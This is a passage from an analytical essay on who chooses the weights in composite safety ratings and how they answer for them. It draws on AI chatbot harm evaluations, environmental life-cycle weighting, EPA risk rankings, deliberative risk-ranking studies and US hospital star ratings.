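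A result of 75 per cent therefore doesn't mean there is a 75 per cent chance that B is safer. That reading would make sense if correct weights existed and the spread expressed how likely each set was to be correct, but if A and B are on a par, there are no correct weights.

A ranking that stays stable under different weights doesn't prove that values don't matter. In *Sensitivity to weighting in life cycle impact assessment (LCIA)*, Prado, Cinelli and colleagues (2019) compared five types of solar panel on up to 17 kinds of environmental damage, using random weights. When they normalised each kind of damage by dividing it by a European or world total, the rankings hardly changed with the weights. The normalised figures differed by up to a factor of 100, so a few kinds of damage dominated whatever their weights. Rankings from an outranking method, which kept the figures on a similar scale,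 changed much more. A rater who reports that a ranking "survives any reasonable weights" should check whether the normalisation had already determined it.

### AI evaluations that leave the weights open

*SHARP* keeps its measurements of harm apart from what it calls policy weights. Three AI judges scored the responses of 11 language models to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Each response received a harm score h between 0 and 1 for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability, which concerns whether its claims are sound. The default formula combines the four:

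H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

If the scores were independent probabilities, H would be the chance of at least one kind of harm. Many of the worst responses have an H close to 1, which makes them hard to tell apart, so the researchers take a logarithm (and add a tiny constant to keep it finite):

L = −ln(1 − H) = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄)

A model's main result is its average L on the worst 5 per cent of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 1.69, and Llama 3.1 405B did worst with 8.40.

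The formula has no explicit weights, but it treats the four dimensions alike, so a score of 0.5 for bias counts as much as 0.5 for ethics. The logarithm also determines how increases in mild harm compare with increases in severe harm. A rise from 0.9 to 0.95 on one dimension adds as much to L as a rise from 0 to 0.5 on another.

*SHARP* recommends sorting models into tiers instead of a strict ranking. The researchers resampled the prompts 10,000 times and found a clear difference in 44 of the 55 pairs of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B, for example, were 0.03 apart, far less than the margin of error. The tiers reflect sampling error, not uncertainty about how to weight the harms. Testing more prompts could therefore separate two models in the same tier, but it could not settle an order that depends on how much weight bias gets relative to ethics.

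Users who want to apply policy weights can multiply them by each model's average harm on the four dimensions. Based on the published averages, this would usually make little difference to the ranking. In 51 of the 55 pairs, one model dominates the other, so no weights could reverse their order. Three of the other four pairs could change places only if a single dimension had more than three quarters of the weight. In the last pair, Mistral Large has less harm than DeepSeek Chat under equal weights, but more if the weight on epistemic reliability rises from 25 per cent to about 32 per cent.

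Measurement and values are not completely separated. The bias score gives 35 per cent of its weight to how many kinds of bias a response shows and 65 per cent to how intense the bias is. *SHARP* calls this split a normative judgment that others may reasonably change. Adjusting only the policy weights would leave the split unchanged.

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a profile with eight dimensions, including safety, fairness, human oversight and efficiency. Each dimension gets a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent), with vetoes for a few critical failures. The framework sets no default weights, because the right ones depend on the use. Anyone who needs a single score for a decision may calculate one, but must declare the weights before scoring, record them and justify them for that use.

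Declaring weights before seeing the chatbots' results prevents people from choosing weights to get the winner they want. Someone who has seen the results knows that moving the privacy weight from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the winner, and can find a reason for whichever weight suits them. Declaring the weights early doesn't make them right, though, and somebody setting the bands still has to decide what level of fairness is as good as "adequate" safety.

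Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, let readers adjust a weight themselves. Their dashboard covers 18 models and four risks from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A slider sets w in the formula

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

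where s is the model's safety score and c is its capability, both out of 100. At w = 0 only safety counts, and at w = 1 the least capable model wins. Suppose one model scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, and another scores 60 and 30. The first ranks higher until w reaches about 0.34.

The slider shows readers an important assumption, how much capability itself adds to risk, but does not let them change the weight of one risk relative to another. The companies' overall scores match a plain average of the four risks, which gives xAI 59.6 and Z.ai 59.3. Z.ai would move ahead if manipulation counted for about 29 per cent instead of 25. Most of the ranking is less sensitive to the weights, because dominance settles the order of 31 of the 36 pairs of companies.

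Readers can also switch from average results to worst-case results, which count only a model's lowest score on each test item. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 49. Choosing which results to use is also a value judgement, in this case about how much consistency matters.

### Do readers need one answer?

A school that has to buy one chatbot gets no help from a result of "no verdict". Critics of partial rankings can also argue that a busy head teacher will weight the harms worse than a specialist would, perhaps by counting the columns in which each chatbot scores better or by looking only at the first column.

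Partial rankings leave fewer pairs of systems unranked than this suggests when harms tend to rise and fall together, as they do in *SHARP* and on the dashboard. If four harms were unrelated, though, one system would dominate the other in only one pair out of eight. With 12 unrelated harms, as many as AILuminate has hazards, this would happen in about one pair out of 2,000. A rater who measures many different harms and rules out few weights may be able to rank almost no pairs.

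The experiments on weighting also give some support to the worry about readers' weighting. People paid too little attention to ranges and gave more weight to anything the list divided into parts. But an expert panel can have the same biases, and its mistakes reach every reader. A specialist may know far more than a head teacher about how often chatbots fail, but not about how much a particular school should care about privacy.

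Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore their dashboard and then rate their own understanding. Twenty gave high ratings for knowing what the score meant, and 15 said the dashboard encouraged them to try other settings. Only 14 were confident about the weights, and only 10 about what the score does not represent. This suggests that people find a headline score easier to grasp than its limits, even when both are on the same screen. But the sample was small and the study relied on self-reports. It did not compare the dashboard with a single grade or check whether anyone made a better choice. A stronger study would ask people which harms they care about, give some of them a profile and others a grade, and see which group more often picks the product that fits their answers.

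According to Prado and colleagues, the international guidelines for assessing products' environmental impact bar companies from publishing aggregated scores when they claim that one product is better than another. This restriction is meant to stop a company from imposing values that the public may not share and that may favour its own product. Companies publish the separate results instead, but can still use weights for internal decisions.

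A safety rater can often give a single answer and state when it would not hold. For the three chatbots, the rater could say that System B is the safest unless 400 more privacy leaks are worse than 100 more dangerous self-harm replies and 20 more weapons failures. The head teacher then has a recommendation and one question to consider, and doesn't have to set any weights. Similarly, the Safety Index could list Anthropic as first unless risk assessment counts for more than half of the total. Where a small change in weights would reverse the order, as with xAI and Z.ai, the rater could report a tie.

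## Who should choose the weights and how they answer for them

A rater needs a set of weights to recommend System B, and even a rater who publishes only robust comparisons has to decide which weights are acceptable. Technical experts, the rating body, the people affected by the harms, elected or appointed officials, or each user of the rating could make these choices.

Technical experts know what the numbers mean. A clinician can say what a dangerous self-harm reply is likely to lead to, and a panel without that knowledge would have little idea what it was weighting. But, as critics of the British drug ranking objected, this knowledge gives experts no special authority over how much each harm should count.

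The case for letting a rating body choose the weights is practical. The body has to publish a rating, it can keep the weights fixed from one edition to the next, and readers who dislike its weights can look for another rating. The last reason is weaker if one rating dominates, or if companies can pick which of several ratings to advertise. Rating bodies also need money, data or access, and may depend on the industry they rate to provide them.

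The people who suffer the harms have the strongest moral claim to choose the weights, but they are hard to recruit. A pupil whose address leaks may never find out, and the victims of a weapon may never have used the chatbot that helped to make it. Those who do take part often know one harm far better than the others. A group of bereaved parents would probably weight self-harm as heavily, and as sincerely, as the privacy campaigners weighted privacy.

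Officials already make trade-offs like these, and voters or courts can overrule them. The main worry is that officials respond to whoever presses hardest. Morgenstern (1987), then director of policy analysis at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes this pressure in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, writing that a homeowner near a waste site was not impressed to hear that other sites scored worse. Congress gave the agency more goals than it could meet and no guidance on which to drop, which shows that elected officials can avoid choosing weights by asking for everything.

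Users know their own priorities best, so a parent choosing a chatbot for home use has a good claim to set the weights. That claim is weaker when the harms fall on strangers, because a buyer who never expects to be the target of a chemical weapon has no selfish reason to give weapons any weight.

### Four tests of accountability

A rater can call itself accountable without giving anyone a way to challenge it. A stricter definition has four parts that an outsider can check:

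- A named person or body chose the weights.
- The chooser published reasons for them as well as the numbers.
- People with a stake in the rating had a chance to object.
- Somebody can revise or overturn the weights, preferably somebody other than the chooser.

The US hospital ratings do fairly well on accountability. CMS is responsible for the weights. Before it adopted the new safety rule, it held meetings over three years, asked for information and then published a formal proposal for comment, according to the Hospital IQR Program. The code for calculating the ratings is public, and Congress or a court can overturn a federal rule. The reasons for the weights are less clear, because calling them "policy-based" identifies who is responsible but doesn't explain why patients' experience should count as much as deaths.

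AI safety ratings generally offer less accountability for their weights. The weights that the Safety Index's reviewers use are confidential, so nobody can object to them. AILuminate's open working group let outsiders take part, but the companies whose products AILuminate would grade could join just as freely.

### Averaging a panel's weights

When panel members disagree, averaging their weights can produce a result that none of them believes. Suppose half of a panel would give privacy a tenth of the total weight and the other half would give it nine tenths. The average is 0.5, and at that weight Systems A and B tie, even though every member thinks one of the two is much safer.

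Averaging also rewards exaggeration. For example, three of five members honestly favour a privacy weight of 0.3 and two favour 0.7. System A wins if the average is above 0.5.

| What the members say | Privacy weights | Average | Safest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.46 | B |
| Two members exaggerate | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 1, 1 | 0.58 | A |
| Everyone exaggerates | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.40 | B |

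In the last row, the average is the share of members on the privacy side. The panel has in effect held a vote and lost all information about how strongly anyone felt. The arithmetic shows that members have a reason to exaggerate, but not how often they would.

Taking the middle answer instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate when only one weight is in dispute. The middle answer is 0.3 whether or not the two privacy supporters exaggerate, but it would also be 0.3 if they had excellent reasons for a much higher weight.

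With three harms, the middle answers may not add up to 100 per cent. If three members each give 60 per cent to a different harm and 20 per cent to each of the other two, the middle answer for every harm is 20 per cent. Rescaling these answers gives equal weights, which no member wanted. It also brings back a reason to exaggerate, because changing one harm's weight now changes the others.

Averaging exchange rates has a different problem, which is that the result depends on how the question is worded. Suppose one member thinks a weapons failure is as bad as 10 privacy leaks, and another thinks it is as bad as 1,000. The average is 505 leaks. But if the analyst asks how many weapons failures equal one leak, the answers are 0.1 and 0.001, which average 0.0505, so a weapons failure equals only about 20 leaks. The members' views are the same in both cases, but the results differ by a factor of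 about 25. A geometric mean gives 100 leaks either way, so it is safer, but it is still a compromise that both members may reject.

### Ranking by discussion

Discussion can show why people disagree before anyone combines their answers. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, designed a procedure in which experts describe the risks and other people, often members of the public, rank them. A typical session goes as follows:

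1. Experts have already chosen the risks and the attributes that matter, such as deaths, injuries and scientific uncertainty. Participants read a standard summary of each risk.
2. Each participant ranks the risks privately.
3. Each participant also ranks the attributes by importance, and the analyst works out what order of risks those answers imply. Participants think about any differences between the two rankings.
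4. The group discusses the risks and produces a joint ranking.
5. Each participant gives a final private ranking and is free to disagree with the group.

The third step lets people catch their own inconsistencies. Someone who says that deaths matter most but ranks a rarely fatal risk first can change either answer. The last step preserves disagreement that an average or a forced consensus would hide.

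Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the procedure with 218 risk managers, using an invented middle school with 22 health and safety risks. Participants' overall rankings were reasonably consistent with the rankings implied by their views on the attributes. People and groups ranked the risks similarly even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. (The British and European drug panels also produced similar rankings from different weights.) Agreement and consistency were lower for a set of risks with high variance.

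Later studies used real hazards. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes five groups of eight or nine people in China who ranked ten environmental hazards. In the United States, 26 members of the public attended three workshops in 2012 and ranked ten threats to homeland security, including earthquakes, pandemic influenza and terrorist attacks. The table shows how closely, on average, participants' private rankings matched each other before and after the sessions.

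| Average correlation between participants' rankings | First ranking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Invented school, risk managers | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Environmental hazards, China | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Homeland security, group 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Homeland security, group 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Homeland security, group 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Agreement rose every time, although the small increase in the second homeland security group could have been chance. The reason for the rise is less clear. In the homeland security study, the group's ranking predicted people's final private rankings nearly twice as strongly as their own first rankings did. They may have learned from one another, or they may have given in to the group. Participants rated the sessions 5.2 out of 6 on average for encouraging different points of view, but people who have given in to a group may not notice it.

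Agreement between groups that never met is better evidence. All three homeland security groups ranked pandemic influenza first or second, and all put anthrax and cyber-attacks in the last two places. They disagreed most about a terrorist nuclear explosion, which one group ranked first and another sixth. Their discussions showed that they disagreed largely about how likely such an attack was. A panel that averaged its rankings without discussing them might have mistaken this for a difference in values.

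*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the Department of Homeland Security used an adapted version of the deliberative method to compare cross-border threats as different as drug smuggling and invasive species. But the method has limits for building a composite score. Experts still choose the attributes and write the summaries, which gives them considerable influence. The 26 Americans were mostly people who answered online advertisements, and each was paid $100 for five or six hours. A session also produces a ranking of particular risks, not exchange rates between harms, so it can't score a chatbot released the following month.

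### An agency that kept four rankings

The EPA ran a larger exercise with its own staff, published as *Unfinished Business* (1987). Over roughly nine months, about 75 managers and experts compared 31 environmental problems, from indoor radon to oil spills. They worked in four groups, each of which ranked the problems by one type of harm: cancer, other health risks, ecological damage, or "welfare" effects such as damaged materials and poor visibility.

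Morgenstern, whose office produced the study, writes that the agency did not try to "add" the four types of risk or decide that any type was more important than another, though he does not present this as a finding that the risks were incomparable. He says setting priorities is generally hard because a common denominator for different environmental programmes is extremely difficult and often impossible to find. Even with accurate figures, he says, the agency would not know how to value birth defects in future generations against more stomach illness now.

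The problem also arose within a single type of risk. EPA's group on non-cancer health risks had no accepted common measure for the very different effects it was comparing. The cancer group could count cases, but it still had to decide how to weigh total cases against high risks to a few people. It ranked mainly by the expected number of cases in the whole population and only noted where a few people, such as workers who applied pesticides, faced very high risks. Someone who thought no individual should face such a risk could have used the same data to defend a different ranking.

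The cancer group also had to make a different kind of judgement because its data had gaps. It ranked workers' exposure to chemicals joint first with indoor radon, although its estimates were only about 250 cancers a year from workers' exposure and 5,000 to 20,000 from radon. The estimate for workers covered four substances, and workers may encounter more than 20,000. Better evidence could show that the group was wrong about how many cancers workers' exposure causes, but not that it was wrong to rank by total cases.

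The separate rankings showed how much an overall ranking would depend on the missing weights. No problem ranked relatively high or relatively low on all four types of risk. Indoor radon ranked high on the two health risks and low on the other two, while global warming ranked low on the health risks and high on the others. A few problems, including ozone depletion and pesticide residues on food, ranked either high on three types or at least medium on all four, so they would have ranked high overall under many different weights.

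In 1989 the agency's new head, William Reilly, asked its Science Advisory Board to review the study. According to EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), he also wanted the board to merge the four rankings into two "to the extent possible", combining cancer with other health risks and ecology with welfare. He did not ask for a single ranking.

The board's committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers did only part of this. Its subcommittee on ecology and welfare sorted problems into high, medium and low risk but did not rank them within those groups. The health subcommittee listed four problems for which the data most firmly supported a high ranking, and doubted that anyone could rank the rest accurately. The committee cited both missing data and unavoidable value judgements, such as whether a risk to old people is more or less serious than the same risk to infants. It concluded that such values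 always would, and should, influence the rankings.

Yet the same committee recommended that the EPA treat reducing ecological risk as no less important than reducing risks to human health. This is the biggest weight in the exercise. The committee gave reasons, including that people depend on ecosystems and that nature has value in itself, and it acknowledged that its policy recommendations went beyond the board's usual work. Readers could therefore see the judgement and dispute it, but they had no particular reason to think that 39 technical experts were the right people to make it.

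Letting the public decide would not have been simple either. According to Morgenstern, the agency's priorities matched opinion polls better than its own risk rankings. The public worried most about problems such as chemical waste and least about problems such as indoor air pollution, which the agency's experts thought caused thousands of cancers a year. Some of this gap probably came from ignorance of the facts, and some may have come from a reasonable view that a risk imposed by a factory is worse than an equal risk in one's own home. A poll that measures only how worried people are cannot show how much each contributed.

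### Banning weights or making them official

ISO 14044, an international standard, prohibits weighted totals in studies meant to support public comparisons of products, including claims that a product is equal to a competitor's. As quoted by NIST, the US standards agency, the standard states that weighting "shall not be used" in such studies and defines it as converting results "by using numerical factors based on value-choices". According to Pizzol et al. (2016), the standard treats weighting as "not scientifically based".

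NIST's software for comparing building products includes several sets of weights to help users interpret the results, but NIST tells anyone making an environmental claim to use the unweighted figures.

The ban does not settle who should choose weights when somebody needs them. A later technical specification from ISO, the body that publishes the standard, recommends no weighting method because all of them rest on value choices. It also doesn't specify who should sit on a panel that sets weights. This is consistent with recommending no method, but an organisation could comply fully with the specification using a panel made up entirely of its own managers.

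The European Commission took the opposite approach and commissioned an official set of weights for its Environmental Footprint, a method for measuring products' impacts. Sala, Cerutti and Pant (2018) developed the weights at the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) from surveys and expert judgement, as described in *Development of a weighting approach for the Environmental Footprint*. According to the JRC's summary (2018), the recommendation reflects both the categories' relevance to overall environmental problems and the robustness of the results.

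The European Commission explains that the robustness factors account for uncertainty and variability in each category's data and methods. Suppose the surveys and experts give toxic pollution and climate change equal weight, but toxic pollution is harder to measure and its factor is half as large. Multiplying by the factors then leaves toxic pollution with half the weight of climate change, although nobody surveyed said it mattered half as much.

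A total that depends heavily on unreliable figures will mislead people, which is a reason to give less weight to harms that are measured poorly. But poor measurement does not show that a harm is small. It would be odd to care less about help with chemical weapons because the test for it was unreliable, and lowering the weight might give a company less reason to support a better test. A rater could instead leave the weight unchanged and show the uncertainty separately.

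Sevenster (2018), in *PEF weighed and found wanting*, objects that the footprint weights blend panel judgements, distance from policy targets and uncertainty, among other things. She calls them "a poor, semi-qualitative approximation". Her complaint matters for accountability as well as accuracy, because if a single number combines what people value with how well scientists can measure it, someone who disagrees cannot tell which part to challenge.

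The centre consulted the footprint's technical advisory board in June 2017 and published the comments in an annex. The report also names its authors, so it meets several of the tests of accountability. But it carries a notice that it does not imply a policy position of the Commission, and that the Commission is not responsible for how anyone uses it. Although such notices are routine, the authors can't answer for weights that become official policy, so the Commission must answer for them when it adopts them.

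### Letting each user set the weights

In 2019 the Yale centre YNHHSC/CORE asked for views on a tool that would let patients choose their own weights for the groups of measures in the hospital ratings. In its example, users rate each of the seven groups as 1 (not very important), 2 (somewhat important) or 3 (very important). The centre would calculate the star ratings in advance for all 3⁷, or about 2,200, combinations.

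The centre worked through an example with one hospital and two users. The hospital scores 0.67 for a user who rates mortality, safety, patient experience and timeliness as very important. It scores 0.56 for a user who cares most about patient experience, timeliness and efficient use of imaging. (The document gives the second score as 0.465, but its numbers add up to 0.564.) Whether the hospital would gain or lose a star depends on how other hospitals score with the same weights.

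The tool would give users less freedom than it seems to. They could make one group count at most three times as much as another, so a patient who cared only about survival could give mortality at most a third of the total weight. The largest official weights at the time were 5.5 times the smallest, so users could not have chosen those weights themselves. The scale also produces importance weights, which have their usual drawback as a guide to trade-offs.

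Most of the expert panel liked the idea, but members wanted thorough testing with users, and one wanted the standard rating to appear alongside the personal one. Patients and their advocates were more divided. Some thought it would be useful, while others expected it to be confusing and burdensome. Hospitals would also lose a common target for improvement. In 2026 the official rating still used one set of weights for everyone.

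The default weights would probably matter more than the tool for changing them, because many people would never change them. Somebody would still have to choose those defaults and answer for them. A chatbot rating may work best if users can weight the harms to themselves, such as leaks of their own data, but the weights for harms to other people are fixed. A head teacher buying a chatbot for a school falls between these two cases, because the pupils bear most of the harm but have no say in the purchase.

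### Whether accountability works

People who choose the weights should answer for them when others bear the results, because evidence alone does not determine the weights. A published rating influences what schools buy and what companies fix, so the people affected have a fair claim to know who chose its weights and why. Someone who weights a list of chatbots for personal use owes nobody an explanation, at least for harms that affect only that person.

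Accountable people can still choose badly, for example by adjusting the weights once they know who would win. Declaring the weights in advance helps with a first edition, but a rater that publishes every year always knows last year's scores. Before CMS chose a version of its safety rule, it had seen estimates of how many hospitals each version would affect, and it needed them to choose sensibly. A panel setting swing weights likewise has to know the range of results on each harm, but it doesn't need to know which company produced which result, so the analyst can hide the names until the panel has finished. The rater can also publish each new ranking under both the old and new weights to show who gained from the change.

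Capture by the companies or hospitals being rated is harder to prevent. Organisations with a rating to protect have more reason to answer a consultation than patients or pupils do. In 2019 some hospitals wanted CMS to compare them only with similar hospitals, while other people thought this would confuse patients. CMS now groups hospitals by how many types of measure they report. This grouping may be statistically sound, since hospitals that report little are hard to compare with the rest. Although the change doesn't prove that hospitals captured the process, it shows why a rater should publish who asked for each change and who opposed it.

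The public can also be inconsistent. People's views change with the question and with what they have just learned, and majority votes among people, like those among harm categories, can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The deliberative experiments suggest that information and discussion reduce disagreement without removing it. These problems are a reason to ask people carefully and then fix the weights for a few years. They do little to justify asking only experts, since the EPA's experts also had to rely heavily on judgement and disagreed about whether a numbered ranking would look more accurate than it was.

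Accountability may also be only a formality, because an agency can publish reasons and collect objections without changing anything. The hospital ratings are the best evidence that accountability can do more. CMS made the code and data public, so outsiders could recalculate the scores and look for problems that would have been much harder to find if the weights had been secret. After Rush University Medical Center complained, the agency withheld its ratings and eventually dropped its statistical model.

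But Rush is a large hospital with staff who could analyse the model in detail. An individual patient with an equally good objection would have been much less likely to be heard. Pupils and fraud victims, among others, are in the same position with an AI safety rating, so a comment page on a website will not be enough. The rater would have to seek them out, pay them for their time as the deliberative studies did, and let someone outside the organisation decide whether their objections justify changing the weights.
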